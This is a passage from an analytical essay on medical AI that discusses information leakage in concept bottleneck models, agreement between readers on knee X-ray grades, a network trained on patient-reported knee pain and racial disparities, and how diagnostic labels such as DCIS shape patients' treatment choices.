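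Without the radiologist's table, the system learned that a collapsed lung often produces an "unremarkable" X-ray, with a weight of 0.46. Perhaps reports on collapsed lungs often describe other parts of the chest as unremarkable. The table ruled out this error, but it came from one radiologist, and the system can't learn a real link that the table leaves out. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrated the risk in the robot experiments. When they imposed a plausible but wrong rule about knees, the model became more accurate before corrections, but the gain from correcting every body part fell from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2.

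### A score that carries the diagnosis

All these designs assume that a score labelled "joint space" describes the joint space and nothing else. Leakage occurs when the score also carries information about the diagnosis that the finding itself does not provide. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, *H*(*y*), measures how uncertain the diagnosis is, in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, *I*(*c*; *y*), measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the finding *c* is known. With *ĉ* for the model's score, the leakage is

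[*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)

or zero if this is negative. Parisini and colleagues use a similar formula for a score that carries information about other findings.

In a hypothetical group of 100 knees, 50 have severe disease. A model scores each knee for narrowing of the joint space, and a score above 0.5 means "narrowed". But the model also detects a bone texture that accompanies severe disease, and this texture shifts the score.

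| Joint space | Severe disease | Knees | Model's score | Model's diagnosis | Diagnosis after the surgeon confirms the finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowed | Yes | 40 | 0.9 | Severe | Severe |
| Narrowed | No | 10 | 0.7 | Not severe | Severe |
| Not narrowed | Yes | 10 | 0.3 | Severe | Not severe |
| Not narrowed | No | 40 | 0.1 | Not severe | Not severe |

The model is right about the joint space in all 100 knees, so a test of its findings would show no errors. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Knowing the true state of the joint space removes 0.28 bits of it, while knowing the score removes all of it, because each of the four score values occurs with only one diagnosis. The leakage is therefore 0.72.

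Now suppose the surgeon checks every knee and agrees with every finding, but enters 1 for "narrowed" and 0 for "not narrowed". The second part gives each knee the diagnosis that went with the nearest score in training, which is 0.9 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 80%.

Joint training encourages leakage because the extra information reduces the error in the diagnosis. But leakage can occur even when the first part never learns from the diagnosis. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which other researchers removed all the 3s and 4s from a set of handwritten digits. The only concepts were "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", so both were false for every image. The model still distinguished odd from even digits with about 69% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Presumably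 some digits look slightly more like a 3 than others do, so their concept scores differed slightly, and the second part learned to use these differences.

Rounding every score to yes or no removes leakage of this kind. When Lockhart and colleagues did this in their own version of the digit test, accuracy fell from 67% to about 50%, the level expected without leakage. But rounding also discards the model's uncertainty about each finding. As a compromise, they ran the first part many times with random pieces of the network switched off, rounded each answer, and averaged the results. Accuracy on the digits stayed at about 50%. On artificial data where uncertainty was informative, the method was right 95% of the time, compared with 52% for simple rounding.

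### Measuring the leak

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true concepts, one model's accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their leakage score and these drops in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was lowest on the only medical dataset, a set of skin lesion images. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces another measure, which has so far been tested mainly on synthetic data.

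Leakage increased when developers put little weight on the concepts, when the second part of the model was too simple for the task, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Putting more weight on the remaining concepts reduced leakage, but not to zero.

Concept embedding models, a newer design, represent each concept with a list of numbers, which leaves much more room for other information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) proposed checking whether a model relies on its concepts by taking most of them away. If it does, it should become much less accurate. But Parisini and colleagues report that concept embedding models identified birds about equally well with up to 90% of the concepts missing.

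*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not prevent the score from containing other information. In principle, the score for "bone spurs" could encode the entire X-ray and still satisfy the objective.

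To test how much unlisted information gets through, the researchers left some attributes off the list of concepts. They then measured how far a model's internal representation reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the listed concepts explained. For pictures of simple shapes, the reduction was 45.5% in an ordinary network and 18.1% in a standard bottleneck model. For photographs of birds, it was 3.8% in both. So the bottleneck held back a good deal of this information for the artificial images but almost none for the photographs.

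Their remedy penalizes anything in a score that the concept's true value does not predict. At its strongest setting, it removed all the measured leakage from the shape pictures, but accuracy dropped from 100% to 30% because the listed concepts were a poor guide to the answer. On the birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, and some leakage remained. Almudévar and colleagues do not count the lost accuracy as a defect, since it came from information outside the concepts, but a patient who wants to know whether she has cancer might.

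### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that an incomplete list of concepts is normal in practice, and that a model without leakage will then often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 of the 112 concepts in the bird dataset, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well.

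Allowing information outside the list need not make corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. With *C* for the listed concepts, *X* for the image, *Y* for the diagnosis and *R* for the unnamed remainder, the first condition is

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

Developers can encourage two properties by adding a term to the training objective that measures the error in the diagnosis when every listed concept has its true value. The first is that the remainder holds all the information about the diagnosis that the image adds to the listed concepts. The second is that each concept's contribution sits in its own component, which a correction can replace without damaging the rest. With this term, models that had gained nothing from corrections began to improve with them.

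Benign leakage is of limited help if nobody has listed the right concept. In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues gave some models a list that did not cover every type of foot. With perfect corrections, the standard model's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.7%, but stayed below the ordinary network's 88%. Three designs that can use information beyond the list did not outperform the ordinary network either. One of them had encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that its second part could not use.

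Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the leaky bird model was no less interpretable by the usual measures. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts it weighted most heavily for each species were also among the top five in the model without leakage. But 500 smaller weights can have a large combined influence. Since one model was right about 26 percentage points more often, the two must have given different answers for at least a quarter of the pictures, and the unnamed values probably caused most of those differences.

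The paper also argues that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions when the list is incomplete. This seems to confuse the prediction with the truth. If the second part receives only yes-or-no findings, they determine its answer completely, even when the answer is wrong. A doctor could see from the list why the model went wrong, but not if the reason lay in an unnamed value.

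Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections less effective when conditions change and may help models learn shortcuts, but he treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. This is a fair reply to critics of one type of model. It is less reassuring for a hospital choosing a diagnostic system, because a main reason to want named findings is to keep the type of scanner from influencing the diagnosis.

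### What a doctor can correct or repeat

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger of correcting a model's concept scores. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for aggressiveness. If a doctor corrects that score, the recommendation may change because the correction removed the information about spread, but the doctor would naturally attribute the change to how the tumour looks.

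Hospitals could check for this before using a model. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded a model's own findings to yes or no and entered them as if an expert had confirmed them. No finding changed, so any loss of accuracy had to come from information that the rounding removed. They ran this test on models whose concept labels came from software. In one case, replacing every uncertain finding with the true answer had reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, and confirming the model's own findings caused a similar drop. Accuracy also fell after corrections on two real datasets.

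A model with benign leakage should do much better on this test, because confirming a finding doesn't change the unnamed values. The doctor can then correct the findings safely, but still can't tell the patient that they are the whole reason for the diagnosis. "The computer graded your knee as severe because the joint space is narrow" might be only partly true, and the patient couldn't tell. In this respect, a leaky model can be more misleading than a breast cancer score with no named findings, because a doctor using such a score at least knows that the reason is missing.

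A clinic could show how much unnamed features change an estimate by running two models, one restricted to yes-or-no findings and one that also uses those features. If the first gave a 40% probability of severe disease and the second gave 70%, the doctor could explain that the findings alone suggest 40% and that the higher figure comes from patterns nobody has named. Whether to rely on the 70% would depend on how well each model's probabilities had matched the results for similar patients.

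## Whose meaning of a finding should a model match?

A clinic that wants to show which part of an estimate comes from named findings must decide whose findings to use. One surgeon may see a definite bone spur where another sees only a possible one. A model cannot match both, so the requirement that it share clinicians' concepts is clear only to the extent that clinicians agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

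Two readers who never looked at the X-rays would still agree on some of them by luck. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two readers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each reader gives each answer. In this invented example, two readers decide whether each of 100 knees has osteoarthritis, first at a surgical clinic and then at a general practice.

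| | Surgical clinic | General practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first reader says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second reader says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

At the surgical clinic, each reader says yes to half the knees, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5². At the general practice, each says yes to 15%, which gives 0.15² + 0.85². The readers disagree about 20 knees in each place, but kappa is much lower at the general practice, where the disease is rarer. Kappas from different groups of patients are therefore hard to compare.

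For a scale with several grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when exact agreement is modest. The knee models of Tiulpin and colleagues, for example, scored 0.83 but matched the experts' exact grade for only about two-thirds of the knees.

Researchers also describe these numbers in different words. *The MOCART (magnetic resonance observation of cartilage repair tissue) 2.0 Ankle Score* follows a common convention of calling a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Specialist learning curves and clinical feasibility* calls almost the same range "moderate".

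### How far readers agree about knees

In recent studies, agreement on the Kellgren–Lawrence grade falls within the range of 0.51 to 0.89 that Kohn and colleagues found in older ones. *Association between knee osteoarthritis and volumetric bone mineral density* reports 0.80 between two radiologists. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Is a Risk Factor for the Development of Dementia* reports only 0.65 between two orthopaedic surgeons, and agreement was no better when the same surgeon repeated the grading. For judging only whether a knee had osteoarthritis, *Development of a convolutional neural network for diagnosing osteoarthritis* reports 0.76 between two readers and 0.89 when one reader judged the images twice.

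*Assessment of a novel deep learning-based software developed for automatic feature extraction* attributes the grade's poor reliability to ambiguous terminology. For example, the bone density study requires "definite" spurs for grade 2, while Westbury, Fuggle and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation*, describe the spurs of that grade as "small". A knee with one large, unmistakable spur and a normal joint space fits the first description but not the second.

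More detailed rules do not necessarily improve agreement. *A proposed modification to the Kellgren and Lawrence classification for knee osteoarthritis* tested a version that grades three parts of the joint separately. Across 210 knees, agreement was between 0.46 and 0.51 on a measure similar to kappa, and it improved only slightly in a second round.

In *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided system for knee osteoarthritis assessment*, experienced surgeons agreed more often about grades, spurs and joint space with an AI system's help. But people who see the same suggestion will tend to agree whether or not it is right. *Artificial-Intelligence-Aided Radiographic Diagnostic of Knee Osteoarthritis* offers better evidence, because grades given with AI help were also more closely related to patients' clinical condition. Even so, the study concludes that the grade "still appears to be a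 weak assessment tool".

Developers usually need one answer for each training image, so readers who disagree may discuss the case or ask a third reader to decide. The resulting data don't show which knees the readers disagreed about. If developers kept every reader's answer, a model could predict what share of readers would call a spur definite. A doctor could then see that readers disagree about what counts as a definite spur.

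### What standard vocabularies settle

Professional bodies have tried to standardise the meanings of findings. The Radiological Society of North America maintains RadLex, a dictionary that gives each radiology term an identifier so that software can recognise different words for the same thing. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, publishes a glossary in which a rounded opacity in the lung is a nodule if it measures up to 3 centimetres and a mass if it is larger. For breast imaging, the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS system lists the words radiologists should use for the shape and edge of a mass. It also ties their overall assessment to a level of risk, so "probably benign" means no more than a 2% chance of cancer.

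These vocabularies set the words and some of the limits, but a person still has to apply them. The 3-centimetre limit helps little when the edge of the opacity is blurred. BI-RADS distinguishes an "obscured" edge, which overlapping normal tissue hides, from an "indistinct" one, which is itself blurred and more suspicious. In both cases the radiologist cannot see a clear edge and has to judge why, so two radiologists who know both definitions may still choose different words.

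### Labels taken from reports

Many chest X-ray models learn from labels taken from the reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care, rather than from readers who were asked about a particular finding. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025) explains that until recently, developers had to train a separate language model for each labeling task. Large language models can now produce accurate and consistent labels at scale from the reports and suitable instructions.

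An accurate label in this sense matches the report, but the report does not list everything the image shows. A radiologist checking the position of a breathing tube may not mention an old scar. "No change since last week" may refer to findings named only in the previous report. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" is neither a yes nor a no, so the developer has to choose a rule for labeling it.

Such omissions affect the probabilities a patient might hear. Suppose radiologists mention a certain kind of scar in 60% of the reports on X-rays that show it, and the software extracts every mention correctly. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give the scar a probability of 60% even on an X-ray that clearly shows it. The model would look well calibrated if tested on labels from the same source, but it would be predicting whether a radiologist would mention the scar.

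### Using patients' symptoms to judge the grades

Counting the person as right whenever a person and a model disagree about a grade assumes that the model should match the person, which is the question at issue. Westbury and colleagues instead compared both sets of grades with the pain and difficulty reported by 359 people aged 71 to 80 from Hertfordshire, England. Their network, trained largely on Osteoarthritis Initiative images, gave the same grade as the human observers only 50% of the time, compared with 63% to 78% in earlier studies of other networks.

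The table shows how well each set of grades separated people with symptoms from people without, as an AUROC.

| Grades from | Pain, men | Pain, women | Impaired function, men | Impaired function, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human observers | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Network | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The observers did clearly better than the network for men and about as well for women. Westbury and colleagues suggest that the small sample may explain the network's low agreement with the observers, but a small sample makes an estimate less certain and doesn't by itself lower it. The network may also have learned the grading habits of the American centre that graded its training images.

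The observers' grades also did better than software measurements of the narrowest joint space or the area of bone spurs, none of which scored above 0.62. Their overall judgement seems to contain information about symptoms that these single measurements leave out. This counts in favour of clinicians' concepts, though an AUROC of 0.70 is still weak.

Part of the weakness lies in how researchers measure pain. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) used data on 2,756 people from the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade alone separated people with and without frequent knee pain with an AUROC of 0.65. Combining all 36 signs and grades that readers recorded from two views of the knee raised this only to 0.66. The study asked participants about pain three times in about two weeks. When the comparison included only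 the 1,066 people who answered yes every time or no every time, the AUROC for the combined signs and grades was 0.74.

Knee pain comes and goes, so repeated answers are probably more accurate. The comparison also left out everyone whose answers varied, and extreme groups are easier to tell apart.

Minciullo and colleagues then used software to extract the shape and texture of the bones, including patterns that readers do not score. The software reached 0.73 for consistent pain, no better than the readers' signs. This is some evidence against the view that X-rays contain much information about pain that clinicians overlook. However, the software may have missed such information because it measured patterns around landmarks that its developers had chosen, while a neural network can learn from the whole image.

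### A network trained on patients' pain

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues published what is probably the strongest case against simply copying clinicians' grades. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Many researchers attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson's team suspected that the grading system was also at fault, since Kellgren and Lawrence had developed it in the 1950s with white British patients. The team trained a network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee.

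The study used 36,369 observations of 4,172 participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, where each observation was one knee at one visit. The network learned from 2,877 participants, and the results come from the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. The pain score ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain.

Training still used clinicians' concepts. The network also had to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 other signs that readers had recorded, which Pierson and colleagues hoped would steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. During testing, it received only the X-ray.

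To find out how much of the racial gap a measure of severity could account for, they fitted this equation:

pain score = *a* + *b* × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + *c* × severity

The size of *b* is the average gap between Black and other patients whose knee disease is equally severe by that measure. Pierson and colleagues repeated the analysis for lower-income patients and for those without a college degree.

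| Severity measure | Racial gap that remains | Share of racial gap accounted for | Share of income gap | Share of education gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6 points | – | – | – |
| Kellgren–Lawrence grade | 9.7 points | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The grade accounted for between 3% and 16% of the racial gap and the network for between 33% and 56%, allowing for uncertainty, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both measures predicted an individual's pain poorly. The grade accounted for 10% of the variation between knees and the network for 16%.

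*An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) explains why predicting a patient's knee pain from an X-ray might be useful, even though asking her is a better way to find out how much it hurts. Before recommending a knee replacement, a surgeon has to judge how much of the pain comes from the joint, because surgery cannot remove pain that comes from elsewhere. If the standard X-ray grade misses causes of pain inside the knee, the surgeon may wrongly conclude that an operation would not help.

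### What the network may have found

Jure Leskovec, a computer scientist and one of the researchers, concluded in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee." He argued that otherwise even an AI model could not find it in an X-ray.

That does not follow, because an X-ray can contain clues to a person's weight, age or clinic, and any of these may be related to pain. Networks can also predict from the same collection of X-rays whether someone avoids beer, which is not a feature of the knee.

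Pierson and colleagues tested this possibility. When they adjusted for clinic, age, sex, weight, earlier injuries and other characteristics, the network's score still predicted pain, although the coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.77. They also trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. This result could still come from a clue that worked at all five sites, though not from one that worked at only one.

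Race itself could be such a clue. Suppose Black patients score 10 points worse on average than other patients, although both groups' knees look equally damaged. A network that recognised race from the image could learn to predict a score 4 points lower for every Black patient. The equation would then leave a gap of only 6 points, so the network would seem to explain 40% of the gap without having found any difference in the joints.

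Pierson and colleagues checked that their score predicted pain within each racial group, but the imaginary network could pass this test too if it also used some real signs of damage. An experiment they ran for a different purpose is more convincing. They trained a network on data without any Black patients, so it could hardly have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, accounting for roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade. The extra reduction may come from signs that are more common in Black patients' knees, as Pierson and colleagues believe, or partly from recognising race.

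If at least some of the result is genuine, the accepted grade misses something that patients feel. It is less clear whether the individual clinical signs also miss it. Those signs and the grade together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, and adjusting for them did not weaken the score's relationship with pain. This suggests the network used something readers had not recorded. But here, as in the bottleneck experiment on the same data, most signs counted as absent in participants who never had a grade of 2 or more, so in those participants the network may have responded to slight changes that a reader would have named if asked.

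The network may have detected a sign people could learn to see and name, a real but diffuse pattern that only software can measure, or a confounder. Different tests would help distinguish these possibilities.

| Test | A sign people can name | A real pattern without a name | A confounder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the score tell which of one person's two knees hurts more? | Yes | Yes | No, if both knees share it |
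| Does the score work in new hospitals with other equipment? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Can readers learn the sign from high-scoring images and use it to predict pain themselves? | Yes | No | Only if they learn the confounder |

Comparing a patient's two knees is especially attractive because it holds income, race, stress, clinic and X-ray machine constant. It needs no new patients, since the Osteoarthritis Initiative has X-rays and pain scores for both knees. Editing a suspected sign into or out of an image could then show whether the network responds to it.

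### Attempts to repeat the result

Hill and colleagues trained another network on more than 50,000 knee images, and it accounted for 14% of the variation in pain. This is close to the 16% that Pierson and colleagues reported, but both networks used images from the same study, so the result is not an independent replication. Hill and colleagues did not test whether their network reduced the racial gap.

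They stress that the network recognised pain the grade would not suggest. Among knees with grade 0, it identified 404 of the 710 that were painful, or 57%. This would be impressive if it rarely flagged painless knees, but in a similar test on knees of every grade, it found 62% of those with pain scores below 90 and wrongly flagged 39% of the others. At the other extreme, of the 88 knees with grade 4 but little pain, it identified only 13 as having little pain.

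Its accuracy for severe pain, meaning a score below 50, is even less informative. The network classified 96% of knees correctly, but it identified only 4 of the 472 with severe pain. A program that always answered "no" would have been just as accurate.

Hill and colleagues argue that the best prediction from an X-ray sets a lower limit on how much pain comes from the knee. That is true only if the prediction uses no confounders. They cropped the images partly to remove marks that identified the clinics, but two of them, Hill and Schilling, later helped to show with the beer experiment how hard such clues are to remove. Unlike confounders, errors in the pain score make any prediction look worse. For people of this age, researchers can't distinguish a change of less than 20 points from measurement error.

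Records of other patients show the same mismatch between grade and pain. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 20,030 patients of an Atlanta health system into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had a typical pain score of 8 out of 10 but an average grade of only 2.5. Black patients made up 54% of this group and 29% of an older group with higher grades and a typical pain score of 4.

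About 20% of the group with less pain had a knee replacement within a year, compared with 13% of the group in severe pain. A rise of one standard deviation in the grade doubled the rate of surgery, while the same rise in pain increased it by about 5%, which could be due to chance. The analysis probably understates the influence of pain because it adjusted for the three groups, which the researchers had formed partly from pain scores. They had no information on income, insurance or what the patients wanted.

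A deep learning model had assigned the grades in these records, so automating the standard grade does not correct its weak relationship with pain. But Alkhatatbeh and colleagues did not train a model to predict pain from the images, and nobody appears to have repeated the main result of Pierson and colleagues outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

### Whether to act on the new score

Pierson and colleagues estimated what would happen if surgeons considered patients for knee replacement based on severe pain and a severe score from the network, instead of severe pain and a high grade. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. They kept the total number of knees classed as severe the same, so some knees classed as severe by the grade would no longer be.

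Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson and colleagues offered no causal explanation for attributing the extra pain to the knee. If stress or physically demanding work causes the extra pain, more surgery would do more harm than good, because the pain would probably return. Grote and Keeling also suggest a simpler remedy, a new grading standard that works for a wider range of people. This would keep the advantages of a shared vocabulary while changing what its terms mean.

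Grote and Keeling do not reject the network, though. In their invented example, a clinician judges pain correctly for 90% of white patients and 70% of Black patients, and an algorithm does the reverse. If the confidence of each reflects how likely it is to be right, the clinician can defer to the algorithm when the algorithm is more confident, and accuracy for both groups may get close to 90%. Grote and Keeling reject a cruder arrangement in which the algorithm assesses all the Black patients and the clinician all the white ones, because it would be degrading and would leave the clinician's biases untouched. They also want clinicians to learn from the algorithm, perhaps with the help of heat maps. The clinician's concepts would then move towards the model's, whereas making AI agree with doctors usually means changing the model.

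Grote and Keeling want evidence from real clinics before anyone uses such a system. For the patient considering surgery, the most useful evidence would be a randomised trial of people with severe pain, a low grade and a high score from the network. If those who had a knee replacement improved much more than those who had other treatment, surgeons would have a good reason to use the score even if nobody could name what the network had detected.

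A name could still be useful if the trial failed. Knee replacement gives a patient new joint surfaces, so if the network had detected a problem in the tissue around the joint, the score would be a reason to look for a different treatment.

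## What do patients need in order to choose by their own priorities?

The name of a finding can change what patients choose, even when their condition and its risks stay the same. Some of the clearest evidence concerns ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells grow inside the milk ducts of the breast but have not spread beyond them. In *Impact of ductal carcinoma in situ terminology on patient treatment preferences*, Omer, Hwang and colleagues (2013) described DCIS to 394 healthy women as "noninvasive breast cancer", a "breast lesion" or "abnormal cells". The treatments offered and the chances of invasive cancer or death were the same under each name. According to The ASCO Post's *Description of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Affects Reported Treatment Preferences*, 47% preferred surgery when it was called "noninvasive breast cancer", 34% when it was called a "breast lesion" and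 31% when it was called "abnormal cells".

The formula for scoring treatments doesn't include the condition's name, so a woman who relied only on the stated outcomes would have chosen the same treatment under all three names. Some women may have read "cancer", thought of more dangerous tumours, and chosen a treatment for a different disease, as the argument that values depend on concepts would predict. Others may have believed the figures but dreaded years of monitoring something called cancer. The name made monitoring a worse outcome for them, so surgery could be a reasonable choice. Women who were good with numbers had higher odds of choosing surgery under all three names, so the choice was not simply due to misreading the risks.

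A later Australian survey found a weaker effect. Among 269 women, 33% of those who heard about "abnormal cells" preferred treatment to watchful waiting, compared with 41% of those who heard about "pre-invasive breast cancer cells", a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then gave each group the other term. Of the women who had heard the milder term first, 18% changed their preference to treatment and 6% changed to waiting. Among those who had heard the cancer term first, similar shares changed in each direction (9% and 8%), perhaps because the effect of a frightening term is hard to undo.

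Women who really have DCIS face the same confusion. In the Canadian focus groups in *Recommendations to improve patient‐centred care for ductal carcinoma in situ*, women said that their clinicians used various and sometimes conflicting terms, and that they had come away thinking they had breast cancer. *The long-term psychosocial consequences of screen-detected ductal carcinoma in situ* notes that women with DCIS tend not to distinguish it from invasive cancer and tend to overestimate their risk of developing invasive cancer. A model could agree with a radiologist on every case of DCIS without correcting these beliefs.

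Doctors' own concept of the condition is not very firm either. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (Ma, Semsarian and colleagues, 2023) reports at most moderate agreement between pathologists distinguishing low-grade DCIS from other diagnoses. In the larger studies it reviews, between about 3% and 11% of women with untreated low-risk DCIS developed invasive cancer within roughly ten years, and women did about as well without surgery as with it. But the studies defined "low-risk" differently, and all of them used old records, so the women who went without surgery may have differed in other ways from those who had it.

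It may be hard to agree on a milder name. In *Labels, Language, and Other Strategies to Improve Communication*, a panel of women and health professionals considered 14 possible names and endorsed none. Some thought that names mentioning cancer were inaccurate. Others found "abnormal cells" too vague, and one woman worried that it would give patients "a false sense of security".

### Names and numbers

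If no name is neutral, clear figures might still make the name matter less. Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*. They asked 1,340 men aged 50 or over to imagine having a low-risk prostate tumour, and 1,435 women to imagine that their male partner had one. A random third of each group read that the tumour was a "cancer", a third that it was a "neoplasm" (a medical word for an abnormal growth) and a third that it was a "lesion".

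Everyone read a description of surgery, radiotherapy and two kinds of monitoring. Half also saw charts showing, for each option, how many men would have problems with erections, bladder or bowels, and how many would have their disease spread within 15 years. The table gives the share who preferred surgery or radiotherapy.

| Name | Men, without figures | Men, with figures | Women, without figures | Women, with figures |
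| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | 16.5% | 12.5% | 27.4% | 17.1% |
| Neoplasm | 12.6% | 7.3% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Lesion | 14.3% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% |

Among women, the gap between the names with the highest and lowest shares shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 4 when they saw the figures. This supports the view that good predictions are enough, because the women seem to have relied less on the name once they knew the probabilities. The men's results fit this view less well, because their gap was 4 points without the figures and 8 with them, although most of the differences between individual groups of men could be due to chance. Bell and colleagues suggest that some people took "lesion" for a euphemism or didn't understand it.

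### Showing patients their X-rays

In osteoarthritis, the findings can have a similar effect. In *Effects of X-ray–based diagnosis and explanation of knee osteoarthritis on patient beliefs*, Lawford, Bennell and colleagues (2025) asked 617 Australians aged 45 or over to imagine seeing a doctor about a knee that had hurt for six months. None of them had consulted a clinician about long-lasting knee pain, though half had recently had some. Each person watched one of three two-minute videos, chosen at random, in which the same doctor diagnosed osteoarthritis.

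In the first video, the doctor based the diagnosis on age and symptoms and said an X-ray was unnecessary. In the second, he reported that an X-ray showed a narrowed joint space and bone spurs. In the third, he also pointed to these findings on the image. All three videos ended with the same information about treatment, including that people with many joint changes do not necessarily have more pain. Viewers then rated their beliefs from 0 to 10.

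| Belief | No X-ray | Findings described | Findings shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I will need a joint replacement at some stage | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Exercise would damage my knee | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Exercise would help | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| I am concerned that my knee will get worse | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| I am confident that the diagnosis is accurate | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

After adjustment, people who saw the X-ray scored 1.1 points higher on believing they would need surgery than people diagnosed without one. They were also slightly more satisfied with the consultation. The difference between seeing the findings and only hearing about them could be due to chance, as could the differences in people's beliefs about whether exercise would help.

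Lawford and colleagues call these effects potentially undesirable, since guidelines recommend exercise first and surgery only for a minority. But part of the change may be reasonable. A person who learns that her joint space has narrowed knows more about her knee than someone who hears only that she has osteoarthritis, and surgeons operate more often on knees with higher grades. The videos also differed in more than whether the person had an X-ray. Only the first said that X-rays can't show what will happen to the knee, which may have reassured people by itself. Because the knee was imaginary, nobody knows whether the viewers would have chosen differently in a clinic.

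The belief that exercise would damage the knee is harder to defend. It was stronger among people who saw the X-ray, although every video had recommended exercise. The interviews in *Living with osteoarthritis is a balancing act* suggest a reason. People with knee osteoarthritis thought of it as wear and tear, and believed that their symptoms directly reflected the condition of the joint surface seen on X-rays. They seem to have got these ideas at least partly from clinicians' explanations.

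An AI model that shares clinicians' concepts will not necessarily lead to better-informed patients. It could correctly mark the spurs and narrowed joint space on an X-ray, and the surgeon could agree with every mark, but the patient could still look at the screen and conclude that she must stop walking. To prevent this, somebody has to tell her how weakly the findings predict pain. Lawford and colleagues suggest that X-ray reports could also mention how common such findings are in people of the same age who have no symptoms. A model can supply this information about frequencies whether or not it names any findings.

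### A decision aid for knee replacement

The decision aid introduced at the start, Joint Insights, gives patients a prediction about surgery instead of an explanation of the image. The first of its three parts explains osteoarthritis and its treatments in simple language and ends with a four-question test. The second contains the questions about pain relief, recovery time and surgical risk, along with questions about whether the patient feels informed, knows what matters most to her, and feels able to decide.

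The third part predicts the result of a knee replacement. It combines regression with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs include the patient's own rating of her mental health. It receives only the Kellgren–Lawrence grade from the X-ray, not the image itself.

One model predicts improvement in pain, stiffness and quality of life. A second model, with an AUROC of 0.72, estimates the risk of serious complications such as an infected joint, a blood clot in the lung or death soon after the operation. The patient and the surgeon receive a report that shows the predictions next to the patient's stated preferences, so the surgeon can tell the two apart.

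The preference questions are not entirely neutral, because they combine what a patient wants with an assumption about which treatment provides it. Each answer lies on a scale from non-surgical treatment to surgery. If a patient wants a great deal of pain relief, her answer falls nearer the surgery end, even though surgery might not relieve her pain that much.

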